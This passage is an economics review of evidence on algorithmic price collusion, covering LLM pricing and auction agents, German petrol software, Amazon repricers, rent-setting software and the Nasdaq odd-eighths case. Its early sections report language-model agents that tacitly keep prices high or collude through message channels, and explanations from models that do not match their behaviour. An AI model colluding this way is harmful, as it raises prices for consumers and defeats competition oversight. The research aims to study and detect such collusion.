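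Bichler and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that an agent that sees its rival's exact prices can recognise a shared high price and stay with it. An agent that works from a summary instead searches for whatever has been profitable, and shifts probability to lower prices whenever a high one fails to sell. The two designs differ in several ways, including what the agent reads, what it produces and how often, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. But the result agrees with Keppo and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek sellers charged less when one of them could not see the other's past prices.

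When Bichler and colleagues paired the first agent with one that worked from summaries and could not see its rival's prices, prices moved in cycles. The first agent set a high price, and the other learned to price just below it and took the customers. Occasionally the first agent briefly cut its price to win some back, then raised it again. Klein found similar cycles among Q-learning programs. An auditor who waited for prices to settle could never test this market, even though both sellers can keep their prices above cost throughout.

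Language-model agents also did well against ordinary learning programs, which spend a long time experimenting. The agent that worked from summaries made most of its profit by undercutting these programs while they were still charging too much. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what each of their other possible prices would have earned. Firms may therefore adopt language models because they compete well against older software, and high prices could follow only once their rivals adopt them too.

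### From sellers to traders

Auctions are closer to asset markets. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Under competition, both bid the full value and earn nothing. If both bid almost nothing, each earns about half the item's value on average.

They again varied one sentence in the instructions. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments often bid well below the value and earned 11.5% of it on average, a collusion index of about 0.23. Agents told that higher bids are more likely to win earned 0.6%, an index of about 0.01. The exact sizes are uncertain because each wording was tested in 12 runs, but the wording again made a clear difference. Both statements are true of any such auction, and a firm could include either without thinking about collusion.

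In a continuous double auction, the system used on stock exchanges, buyers and sellers post offers continuously and trade whenever two offers match. Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had language models act as sellers in such a market. The sellers were more inclined to collude when they could send each other messages. Fish and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models also used the communication channels available to them to collude. Collusion through messages is explicit rather than tacit, so these results matter for firms whose agents can write to each other, but they don't show what traders would do on an anonymous exchange.

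Such traders would see only a market price that combines everyone's orders, whereas sellers in the pricing experiments can nearly always see exactly what their rivals charged. Fish and colleagues added random changes in demand, and prices stayed high. But the changes were small, moving a seller's sales by less than 3% at a typical price, and the rival's price remained visible. The test of DeepSeek sellers with unequal information suggests that collusion would be weaker among the traders, though it hid prices from only one of the two sellers.

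Shared error among traders is also harder to tell from collusion. In the earlier example, two traders know that an asset is worth €112, and each buys 40 units if they compete and 30 in a cartel. Suppose instead that two agents built on the same model both read a company report too cautiously and believe the asset is worth €109. If they compete on that belief, each buys 30 units, the price rises to €106 and each earns €180. Their orders, profits and the price are the same as in a cartel, although each agent was trying to compete.

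Testing one agent alone would help distinguish collusion from a mistaken belief about the value. A lone trader that knows the value is €112 should buy 60 units, while one that believes it is €109 would buy only 45. Fish and colleagues made a similar check when they first had each model set prices without a rival. Repeating the two-agent experiment with different news would also help, because the agents might sometimes overestimate the value. If both believe it is €115 when it is €112, each buys 50 units and earns only €100, which no cartel would choose. A model that always underreacts to news would be harder to detect this way, and its errors would be as harmful as collusion to people who rely on the price.

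### Reasoning, imitation or wording?

Language models can solve pricing problems. Keppo and colleagues gave their DeepSeek model the demand formula, with unusual numbers so that it could not rely on a remembered answer. Its prices were within 5% of the best price in 42 to 48 of 50 attempts, depending on the task. Without the formula, in a test with no rival, it came within 1% of the best price after 224 periods. These results and the effect of patience on this model make some strategic reasoning plausible. Such reasoning does not explain GPT-5-mini's prices far above the cartel level or the Gemini sellers that settled at 3.00.

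Behaviour that looks strategic can also come from a simple rule. Bichler and colleagues reproduced the pricing of their summary-based agent with a short program that keeps most of its previous probabilities, adds weight to recently profitable prices and occasionally tries a slightly higher one. This rule explains why the agent prices competitively against a copy of itself and undercuts slower programs.

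Language models may also keep prices high because they imitate their training texts, which include business advice and economics papers, many of which warn against price wars. People who follow such advice seem to do well. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with weaker cognitive skills favoured undercutting and earned less than those with stronger skills, who preferred to keep prices high. A model could repeat this advice without evaluating whether it applies. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that even documents about antitrust cases influence how models set prices, but nobody can yet reliably trace a particular answer to particular training texts.

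Researchers have published the simulated market's costs, demand formula and benchmark prices many times since 2020, so a recent model may have learned from those papers. Fish and colleagues multiply all prices by 3.2 or 10 in some runs, which makes the numbers less familiar but leaves the structure the same. A better test would use a new demand formula with a cartel price that is not a round number, then change that price partway through. Agents that reason about profit should adjust their prices after the change, while agents that imitate would be more likely to keep their old ones.

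Experiments that changed only the prompt's wording show that it affects prices. Wording can lower prices as well as raise them. GPT-5-mini sellers with full information charged close to cost when Keppo and colleagues told them to avoid collusion. But the effect of wording is compatible with the other two explanations. A sentence about profitability could lead a model to reason about its rival's response or to draw on business writing in which sensible firms avoid price wars, and the price would be the same either way.

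The agents' own explanations cannot settle whether they colluded. Lee treats them only as descriptions, because research has shown that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Half of the all-DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, yet the agents in those markets also described this as tacit collusion. Asking a model in advance is no more reliable. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it answered no.

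## Evidence from deployed pricing algorithms in goods and housing markets

Researchers studying a real market usually see only the prices, so they have to work out which sellers use pricing software, what kind it is and what those sellers would have charged without it. In a simulation, they choose the pricing programs themselves and can force one to cut its price.

The software in these studies also varies. Some of it may be self-learning, like the Q-learning programs in the simulations, and some only follows a fixed rule that a person wrote, such as "charge one cent less than the cheapest rival". Sometimes one vendor's program sets or recommends prices for many competitors. Only evidence about self-learning programs bears directly on whether algorithms learn to collude by themselves.

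| Market | Software | How researchers know who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol stations | Possibly self-learning, possibly from a shared vendor | They infer it from sudden changes in pricing |
| Sellers on Amazon | Fixed rules | They have data on sellers that start using repricing tools |
| Large online retailers | Fixed rules that react to rivals | They infer it from the timing of price changes |
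| American rental flats | One vendor's program, used by many landlords | They collected landlords' software choices by hand |

### Finding the software in petrol prices

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) point out in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that firms rarely disclose their pricing technology. Their main study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), covers German petrol stations, which must report every price change to a public database within a minute. The researchers had prices for about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018, but no list of which ones used pricing software. Trade publications suggested that such software became widely available in Germany in 2017, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly.

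In a draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) measured how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each measure, they used a statistical test to find the week of the sharpest change. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations, 3,323 in all, met this definition, and more than half of the changes came in the spring or summer of 2017.

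The changes were modest. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from an average of six a day to nine, and those with a break in reaction time responded to a rival in 54 minutes instead of 64. A manager who began checking rivals' prices more often could produce the same pattern. The version the journal accepted used more specific signs of adoption. It dropped the size of price changes and added how strongly a station reacted to oil prices and local weather, according to a summary by Clark and Ershov (2023), also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The accepted version again classed about 20% of stations as adopters.

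Nobody outside the industry knows which software these stations installed. A German trade magazine reported in December 2017 that a program from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to stations since that summer, and Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany widely adopted it. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

Reaction time, one of the signs of adoption, could also change without any new software. If two managers began to follow each other's prices closely, both stations could look like adopters, and the habit itself could raise their margins. Assad and colleagues checked for this by leaving out reaction time and, separately, by dropping the roughly 30 two-station markets in which both stations appeared to adopt in the same month. Their results held in both cases.

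### How much margins rose

The average station earned a margin of 8.3 cents a litre over the wholesale price, after tax. Assad and colleagues found almost no difference in margins when they compared stations that adopted the software with those that didn't, adjusting for local conditions. But adoption wasn't random. Adopters tended to be in denser areas with more competitors, and some may have installed the software because business was changing.

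To get around this, the economists used the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts but should not affect its margin in any other way. A brand's headquarters may help with training and equipment, which would make a station more likely to adopt for reasons unrelated to its own neighbourhood. With this method, they found that margins rose after adoption. The size of the increase differed between versions of the paper, the first of which was Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020).

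| Change in margin | 2020 version | 2021 version | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adopting station | +9% | +9% | about +15% |
| Small market where every station adopts | +28% | +38% | almost +40% |
| Small market where only some adopt | No change | No change | No increase |

A small market means two stations in the drafts and two or three in the accepted version. The definition of an adopter also changed with each version, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

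If the software only predicted demand or tracked wholesale prices better, stations with no competitor nearby should benefit too. In the 2021 draft, stations with competitors in their postcode gained 0.9 cents a litre, while those alone in their postcode gained a statistically insignificant 0.3 cents. The standard error for the lone stations is 0.5 cents, so the gap between the two groups could easily be chance.

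Markets with two stations give a clearer result. When both stations adopted algorithmic pricing, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents and the pump price by 4 cents, or about €2 on a 50-litre tank. When only one adopted, margins did not change significantly at either station. These estimates are also very uncertain: only about 100 postcodes had two adopters, and the 95% confidence interval for the margin increase runs from roughly 10% to 66%.

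The result for single adopters also counts against a non-collusive explanation, Brown and MacKay's theory of repricing speed, in which a single fast seller is enough to raise both sellers' prices. Assad and colleagues looked for this effect at stations whose rival had adopted a pricing algorithm and did not find it.

The strongest alternative explanation is a change in brand policy. If a brand's headquarters told its stations to match rivals' price cuts quickly, many of them would change their pricing at about the same time, and Assad and colleagues' method would class them as adopters. Margins might then rise wherever the neighbouring brand had the same policy, without any self-learning software. The effect disappeared when the economists replaced the station's own brand with a randomly chosen one, which makes a nationwide trend an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out a policy change within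 the brand.

A second instrument, the availability of fast internet in the area, avoids this problem because headquarters does not control it. Estimates using this instrument also show higher margins after adoption, but in the 2020 version they were about five times as large as the main estimates, which makes them hard to take at face value. The instrument cannot be used for the two-station markets because both stations have the same local internet, so the most important finding depends entirely on the brand instrument.

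### What the slow rise suggests about learning

Margins in two-station markets did not jump when the second station adopted.

| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin per litre | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | +0.6 cents | 0.4 |
| 7 to 12 months | +1.2 cents | 0.6 |
| More than a year | +3.9 cents | 1.8 |

Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs learned to collude. They argue that programs that had merely failed to learn to compete would have charged high prices from the start and perhaps lowered them later. They also note that profits in the simulations of Calvano and colleagues barely moved for the first 500,000 periods, which is over a year if each period lasts a few minutes.

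The match with the simulations may be a coincidence. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes only about 3,300 changes a year. It gets close to 500,000 decisions in that time only if the program reconsiders the price about every minute and usually leaves it unchanged. Vendors also train their software on past data before a station uses it, which should shorten the learning.

A slow rise doesn't rule out learning bias either, because that bias also took time to emerge among the trading programs of Dou and colleagues. People can also take a long time to reach high prices, as Assad and colleagues note of cartels in vitamins and Canadian bread, and of petrol sellers in Australia. Station managers who were getting used to new software, or to each other, might also have raised prices slowly.

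Stations' responses to each other are more informative. After both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, each was 18 percentage points more likely to answer a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The station that was usually more expensive also undercut the cheaper one less often. In markets without adopters, this happened on about 10% of days. The estimated fall of 13 percentage points is larger than that, so the exact figure cannot be right, though the direction may be.

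Matching price cuts this fast could sustain high prices in the way punishment does. But a person could easily write a fixed rule to match every cut, and it would have the same effect. In 2015, before the period of the study, Shell promised members of its loyalty scheme to match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within half an hour. Other researchers found that this quickly raised average petrol prices. The results of Assad and colleagues do not depend on Shell stations, but Shell's promise shows that matching does not require a learning algorithm.

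The little that vendors have published does not show whether their programs can learn to collude. An article on a2i's program describes a neural network that predicts results from prices, sales, traffic and competitors' prices. It does not mention deliberate experiments with prices, which Q-learning needs. Assad and colleagues consider the description closer to passive learning, in which a program only adapts to what rivals have done. Milgrom and Roberts proved in 1990 that sellers who learn this way and maximise only current profit cannot reach a collusive equilibrium. But the article also cites research on reinforcement learning and suggests that the program plans prices ahead, in which case the proof would not apply.

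Rival stations may also have bought the same pricing program. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software, because a price increase caused by one vendor supplying both stations calls for a different response from one that two separate programs learned. German petrol comes closest to autonomous collusion of the markets in this section, but nobody has confirmed that the programs there learn in the way such collusion requires.

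### Amazon sellers that reset their prices

Repricing tools on Amazon are easier to interpret because they mostly follow rules that people wrote. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff compared prices before and after sellers began using them. Sellers that adopted the tools cut their own prices by about 17%, and overall market prices fell by nearly 10%, which suggests that automation at first increased competition.

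Vendors of the tools then developed "resetting" strategies to escape the price wars. In an invented example, two sellers each use a rule to charge one cent less than the other, and the price has dropped from €20 to €12. One night, the first seller's tool raises its price back to €20. The second seller's tool follows its rule and raises its price to €19.99, and the undercutting starts again. Prices have risen without the sellers contacting each other or the programs learning anything.

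Musolff found that competitors followed such increases. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting. Part of this rise may only reverse the earlier fall. If a market's price first fell by the average of 9.67% and then rose by 11.4%, it would end up less than 1% above where it began. This comparison is rough because the two averages come from different groups of markets, but a rise from the bottom of a price war does not necessarily put prices above the competitive benchmark.

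The cycles resemble the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's simulations, but Musolff finds that the data better fit a model in which sellers choose a pricing rule and let it run instead of choosing each price. In that model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, so prices could rise well beyond the measured 11.4% if sellers kept the same tools and more of them switched to resetting. So far such cycles are rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

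The main weakness of this evidence is that sellers choose when to adopt a strategy. If a seller starts resetting its prices after an unusually intense price war, prices might have recovered anyway. This would explain some of the average price increase, but not why rivals follow individual resets.

More recent work on Amazon suggests that learning programs could lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) considers sellers whose programs choose advertising as well as prices. In slides on this research, Zhao concludes that algorithmic pricing can benefit consumers who compare only a few products, and reports supporting evidence from Amazon. This may be because sellers spend less on advertising when their programs compete less hard for it, and can pass part of the saving on to customers.

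Zhao infers which Amazon sellers use algorithms from how closely their prices move together. This approach follows Chen and colleagues, who looked for sellers whose prices tracked a target such as the lowest price for the product. Prices can also move together because sellers share a supplier or copy each other by hand. The finding is best read as a reason not to assume that coordination between programs always harms buyers, not as a measurement of what self-learning software has done on Amazon.

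### Online retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay based their theory of repricing speed on hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Some retailers changed prices at any hour, while others did so only once a day or once a week. The economists could therefore compare the same product across retailers with different technology.

Brown and MacKay report that the faster retailers reacted quickly when a slower rival changed its price, as a program with a fixed response to rivals would. Price differences between retailers also matched differences in their technology. MacKay and a co-author argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) that the features that raise prices in the theory are already standard at the largest online retailers, including Amazon and Walmart.

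The data show the reactions and the price gaps directly. The conclusion that every retailer would charge less if all repriced at the same speed comes from the economists' model, because no such market exists for comparison. A simpler possible explanation for the price gaps is that a retailer with low costs and price-conscious customers has more reason to invest in fast repricing and would be cheaper in any case. Quick reactions to slower rivals are harder to explain by costs alone.

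The petrol study found no effect from a single adopter, which seems to contradict the theory. This may be because German petrol stations without the software already changed their prices several times a day, whereas an online retailer that reprices weekly gives a faster rival days to respond. Cutting the reaction time from 64 minutes to 54 hardly creates the kind of advantage the theory describes.

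### Rent-setting software

Many American landlords use software from RealPage to set rents. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) recounts how a RealPage executive was asked what part the software had played in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville and answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly". A vendor has an interest in claiming such effects, and his remark could describe software that spots rising demand early or software that helps landlords keep rents above the competitive level. Tenants have sued, alleging the second.

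Calder-Wang and Kim (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tried to separate the two. They collected information on which property managers had adopted rent-setting software, combined it with rents and occupancy in apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019, and compared buildings that used the software with others in the same market.

If the software helps landlords respond to demand, buildings that use it should raise rents more than their neighbours when demand is strong and cut them more when it is weak, to avoid empty flats. Calder-Wang and Kim found this pattern. A cartel would have less reason to cut rents faster than everyone else in a downturn, so this part of the software's effect looks like an improvement in pricing.

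To test for coordination, they asked whose profit the rents seemed to maximise. Suppose a landlord has 100 tenants who each pay $1,000 a month. If the rent goes up to $1,050, six tenants leave and the landlord's monthly income falls from $100,000 to $98,700. A landlord who cares only about this building would keep the rent at $1,000. But if four of the six tenants move to a building that uses the same software and pay $1,000 there, the two buildings together earn $2,700 more than before, so a program that maximised their joint income would recommend the increase.

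Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how readily tenants switch between buildings, then calculated the rents that would maximise each landlord's own profit and the rents that would maximise landlords' joint profit. The joint-profit rents fitted the data better. They estimated the resulting increase at about $25 a month per flat in buildings that used the software.

The $25 estimate depends on a model of how tenants choose, whereas a comparison of rents before and after adoption would not. If buildings with the software had higher costs than the model assumed, or improved in ways the data don't record, their rents would look coordinated when they were not. Landlords may also adopt the software in neighbourhoods where they expect demand to grow. Miklós-Thal and Tucker showed in theory that better forecasts can make coordination harder, because a firm that foresees strong demand has more to gain from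 undercutting its rivals.

The rental case also differs from one in which two programs learn separately, because the landlords share a vendor. The vendor may have data from many landlords and can design one program with all of them in mind, so rents can rise together even if the software never learns to predict or punish a rival. The rental study is therefore stronger evidence about shared software than about autonomous collusion.

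## Evidence from real financial markets

The best-documented dispute over collusion among securities dealers is about human dealers. It began on Nasdaq, an American stock market where dealers post their prices on a shared computer screen. Studies of algorithmic trading came later, and most find that it made trading cheaper.

### The missing odd eighths

In the early 1990s, most American share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. On Nasdaq, ten or more dealers typically quoted prices for the same stock. The inside spread was the gap between their highest bid and their lowest ask.

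Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads could explain this. If dealers use only even eighths, the inside spread cannot fall below 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares at the ask and sold them at the bid would then lose at least $250, compared with $125 at a spread of one eighth.

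Newspapers reported the finding on 26 May 1994, and Nasdaq immediately condemned most of the study (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The next day, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple's dealers did the same on the following trading day (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*).

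Dealers' costs cannot have halved overnight, but the press was only one source of pressure. Two days before the reports, about a hundred traders attended a meeting on spreads at the offices of the bank Bear Stearns. The president of their trade association told them to narrow spreads voluntarily or face regulation. Officials of the NASD, the industry body that oversaw Nasdaq, warned that large companies might move to the New York Stock Exchange and showed slides of stocks with wide spreads. The stocks whose spreads narrowed first had been on those slides. Later studies found no such sudden change in the other stocks that Christie and Schultz had identified.

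Dealers in less famous stocks also sometimes started or stopped using odd-eighth quotes abruptly. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers started using them and 58 whose dealers stopped. The switch often took less than a day, and spreads changed sharply when it happened.

### What the investigators found

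The US securities regulator, the SEC, and the Department of Justice both investigated, and in 1996 both described the same convention. A dealer whose own spread, the gap between its bid and ask, was 75 cents or more quoted only in even eighths of a dollar. It might move from $20 and $20¾ to $20¼ and $21, but not to $20⅛ and $20⅞. To use odd eighths, it first had to narrow its spread, which made it more likely to have to trade when it didn't want to.

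The SEC analysed more than 18 million quote changes. Over 80% of the roughly 3,200 domestic stocks in Nasdaq's top tier followed the convention. Dealers whose own spreads were 75 cents or more used odd eighths less than 5% of the time. Nasdaq's rules allowed one dealer to quote a spread of 62.5 cents while others quoted 75, but this happened less than 0.8% of the time, perhaps because it would have been unclear which part of the convention applied.

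On Instinet, a private trading system open to professionals but not to small investors, the same dealers used odd and even eighths about equally often, for the same stocks and in trades of similar size. In May 1994, about 85% of the prices they displayed on Instinet were better than the best price on Nasdaq. Dealers had to quote both a bid and an ask on Nasdaq, but on Instinet they could choose to post an order only when they wanted to trade. That might explain why their Instinet prices were better, but not why odd eighths were missing from Nasdaq.

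Dealers also enforced the convention. They made complaining or mocking telephone calls to those who broke it, and refused to trade with some of them. After one firm narrowed its spread in Microsoft, a trader at another firm retaliated by narrowing the spread in Cisco, which he knew the first firm traded heavily. In the theory's terms, this was punishment carried out in a different stock.

In *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), the Department of Justice accused 24 dealers of fixing prices. Their quoting convention had existed for at least three decades, and investigators found no evidence that all the dealers had ever expressly agreed on it. Traders said they had learned it from senior colleagues as the professional way to quote. The department argued that a shared commitment, enforced by pressure and refusals to trade, was still an illegal agreement. The dealers settled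 without admitting anything.

The Nasdaq case is only a partial precedent for collusion among programs, because it was not purely tacit. The convention may have spread without an agreement, but dealers used the telephone to maintain it. The case does show that spreads can be wide even with many competitors, since more than 500 dealers could have started quoting any Nasdaq stock at two days' notice.

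### Collusion, habit or cost?

Several economists rejected the charge of collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer even if another dealer posted the best price first. Dealers then have little reason to improve their quotes, because doing so wins them few extra orders. Cornerstone Research's *NASDAQ Market Makers Antitrust Litigation* describes research commissioned by the accused dealers' lawyers that concluded collusion was "extraordinarily unlikely" to explain the quotes.

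In the model from *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997), a minimum price step can keep spreads above cost even when dealers compete, but dealers can also coordinate on wider spreads by avoiding odd eighths. This doubles the price step, and anyone watching the screen can see whether a dealer is following the convention.

Stocks that left Nasdaq offer a more direct way to separate costs from collusion. If a stock had a wide spread because it was costly to trade, the spread should have stayed relatively wide on another exchange. Barclay (1997), who was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers, compared spreads before and after 472 such moves. Spreads fell sharply for stocks that Nasdaq dealers had quoted almost entirely in even eighths, and much less for the others.

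Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, repeated the comparison with 1,044 stocks. Many stocks quoted in both odd and even eighths already had spreads of about one eighth, which could not narrow further on the new exchange. Once Benston removed these stocks and those with spreads of $1.50 or more, spreads fell more for the remaining stocks quoted in both. The contrast that Barclay found came from only 21 rarely traded stocks with very wide spreads, and it did not change after 1994, when the alleged collusion had supposedly ended. The paper remained an unpublished draft after a journal rejected it, and the NASD had once hired Benston to review the original research.

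The objection about spreads that could not narrow is a good one, but the remaining stocks are a poor comparison group. The SEC found that dealers discouraged each other from narrowing spreads even when the convention allowed it, so stocks quoted in odd eighths may have had inflated spreads too. The convention also faded slowly, with about 68% of stocks still following it in July 1995, so comparing spreads before and after May 1994 would understate any effect of ending it.

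Benston argues that wide spreads protected dealers from better-informed traders. A dealer had to honour its quotes for at least 1,000 shares, and an automatic system for small orders could make it trade up to 5,000 before it could change its price. But spreads did not narrow overall after new rules cut that exposure to 1,000 shares in January 1994.

Benston accepts that some dealers tried to fix prices and doubts only that they succeeded. The tapes and the Instinet quotes are strong evidence that the convention restrained competition. How much it added to the average spread is less certain, because part of any stock's spread covers real costs and risks. In January 1997, Nasdaq began to include dealers' prices on systems such as Instinet in the best bid and ask it displayed. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) attribute this change to the investigations.

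### Fast traders enter a Canadian exchange

Some unusually good data on algorithmic traders comes from Alpha, a Canadian stock exchange that opened in November 2008. *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) uses records of every order there for nearly four years, with anonymous codes for traders that connected directly. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and seldom hold a position for long. None traded on Alpha in its first five months, and 11 then arrived one after another.

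Brogaard and Garriott could not tell from the codes which traders were high-frequency firms, so they classified a trader as one only if it carried less than 15% of its daily volume overnight and switched often between buying and selling. They then examined what happened in each of 279 stocks when another high-frequency trader arrived, using other stocks on Alpha to account for the exchange's growth.

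Alpha's spreads were at first wider than those on the much larger Toronto Stock Exchange. They narrowed when the second and third fast traders arrived in a stock, but resembled Toronto's only after the fourth arrived. Trading costs for everyone else fell when the new trader mainly posted quotes for others to accept. When it mainly accepted other traders' quotes, there was slight evidence that these costs fell and no sign that they rose.

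Alpha's wide spreads attracted fast traders, so their arrival was not random. But Brogaard and Garriott could not use recent spreads, volatility or volume to predict when the traders would arrive, which makes it less likely that spreads were about to narrow anyway.

The gradual narrowing matches what Colliard and colleagues found in simulations of learning dealers. It also matches ordinary competition in quantities, the explanation Brogaard and Garriott prefer. In the simplest model, with identical firms and linear demand, a single firm's markup is half the gap between its cost and the highest price anyone would pay. The markup falls to a third of that gap with two firms, a quarter with three and a fifth with four. Prices therefore fall a little with each new competitor, even though no firm colludes or makes a mistake.

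The study shows that another fast competitor narrowed spreads on Alpha. The comparison with Toronto also cannot establish whether spreads fell to the competitive level or the competitors kept some market power. Fast traders were active in Toronto too, and the trader codes on Alpha cannot be used to tell whether they were the same firms. If Toronto's spreads were above the competitive level, Alpha's could have converged to them and still been above it.

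### Effects on spreads and price discovery

In April 2012, Canadian regulators made algorithmic trading more expensive by changing their fees in a way that penalised traders who submit and cancel many quotes. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that trades, quotes and cancellations then fell by 30%, while spreads across the market rose by 9%. Institutions paid more to trade immediately, but small investors did not.

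A 9% rise widens a 10-cent spread to 10.9 cents. Firms that kept quoting may have caused some of the increase by passing the fee on to clients. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that fast traders mainly widen spreads.

Aldridge reviews further studies with mostly favourable results. Hendershott and colleagues found in 2011 that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. In 2014, Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders tended to buy before lasting price rises and sell before lasting falls, and to trade against temporary pricing errors. Such trading speeds up price discovery, the process by which prices move towards fundamental values.

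The benefits can disappear under stress. In the flash crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Aldridge cites research showing that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse as liquidity vanished. Liquidity can vanish without collusion, since competing dealers also withdraw when quoting becomes too risky.

### Why cheaper trading does not rule out collusion

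These studies compare markets with more and less algorithmic trading, but a test for collusion has to compare a market with its competitive benchmark. Suppose human dealers have costs of 8 cents a share and charge a spread of 10 cents. Programs then replace them, costs fall to 3 cents and the spread falls to 6 cents. The spread is 40% lower, but the dealers' profit has risen from 2 cents a share to 3. A study of spreads would correctly report an improvement, even if the programs had not learned to compete.

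Price discovery can improve in the same way. If good news raises an asset's value from €100 to €112, human traders might take an hour to move the price to €108. Algorithmic traders that place smaller orders might move it to €106 within a second and leave it there. The price would respond much sooner, but later in the day it would be €6 below the asset's value instead of €4.

Collusion among a few firms can also be hard to detect in an average. If all 279 Alpha stocks had the same competitive spread and collusion widened it by 50% in 10 of them, the average spread would rise by less than 2%.

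The favourable findings are therefore good evidence that algorithms don't generally make markets worse. They provide much less evidence about programs that learn by trial and error. The Canadian data end in 2012, and the findings of Hendershott and colleagues are older.

### How much trading is by programs that learn?

The tests for high-frequency traders on Alpha would not distinguish self-learning programs from those that follow fixed rules if both bought, sold and closed their positions in the same way.

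Knowing that a firm uses machine learning would not show whether its trading programs could learn to collude like those of Dou and colleagues. Many trading systems could use machine learning to forecast prices and then place orders by a fixed rule. Such a system might react to rivals because its forecasts depend on their orders, but it wouldn't learn from its own profits that smaller orders earn more, as the programs of Dou and colleagues did. A count of firms that use artificial intelligence would include firms with either kind of system.

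Reinforcement learning has at least one public use in stock trading. In 2023, American regulators approved a Nasdaq order type called Dynamic M-ELO, which trades at the midpoint between the best bid and ask after a short wait. A reinforcement-learning program adjusts the wait to market conditions, which is meant to keep the order from trading just before the price moves against it. The program belongs to the exchange and does not choose prices or quantities to earn a trading profit, so it is not evidence that rival traders have learned to collude.

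The Nasdaq investigations concerned people, and the Canadian studies did not examine whether any trader's software learned, so neither documents collusion among self-learning programs. The evidence for autonomous collusion in securities trading comes from simulations like those of Dou and colleagues and of Colliard and colleagues.

The lack of a known case of collusion among AI trading agents is only weak evidence that none exists. The Nasdaq pricing convention lasted for decades before Christie and Schultz published their findings. Members of an NASD committee had discussed it in front of senior staff in 1990, but the NASD did not investigate.

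### Why collusion is hard to detect

The Nasdaq investigators listened to about 4,500 hours of recorded telephone calls and questioned more than 225 people under oath. Programs that learn independently make no such calls, and their strategies are contained in code and stored estimates that firms keep secret. A person who runs such a program may not know why it avoids aggressive orders.

The missing odd eighths were also an unusually visible clue, because dealers had no cost-based reason to avoid $20⅛ but accept $20¼. Learning programs could settle on wider spreads or smaller orders without leaving a similar gap in quoted prices, although language-model agents that favour round numbers might leave one.

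To identify collusion among informed traders, an investigator also has to know what information they had, because shared caution about the news can produce the same orders and prices as collusion.

Measuring a dealer's profit is easier than deciding how much of it is excessive. Suppose a dealer earns an average of half a cent a share, but later price changes make the profit on each trade vary, with a standard deviation of 10 cents a share. The average would be two standard errors above zero after about 1,600 independent trades, which might take less than a day in a busy stock. But the half-cent could be compensation for risk, a return on expensive technology or the result of weak competition, and observing more trades would not show which.

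The race for speed makes the benchmark even harder to calculate. When news arrives, fast traders try to trade at old quotes before dealers can change them. Aldridge explains that dealers widen their spreads to recover their losses on these trades, so any estimate of the competitive spread has to include those losses.

### What a test would need

The Nasdaq investigators could use Instinet as something close to a benchmark, because the same dealers quoted the same stocks there under different conditions. Testing learning programs for collusion would require a similar comparison, along with data that public price records don't contain.

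| Data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Trader identities that stay the same across exchanges | To compare one firm's behaviour with different rivals |
| Every order, including cancelled and failed ones | To see attempts to undercut that never led to a trade |
| Records of which programs learn, from what data, and when they change | To separate learned behaviour from fixed rules |
| The forecasts each program had when it traded | To tell deliberate restraint from a weak forecast |
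| Each firm's inventory and costs | To estimate the competitive spread |

Aldridge describes a study of the London Stock Exchange that used failed orders to measure races between fast traders, which do not appear in ordinary trade records.

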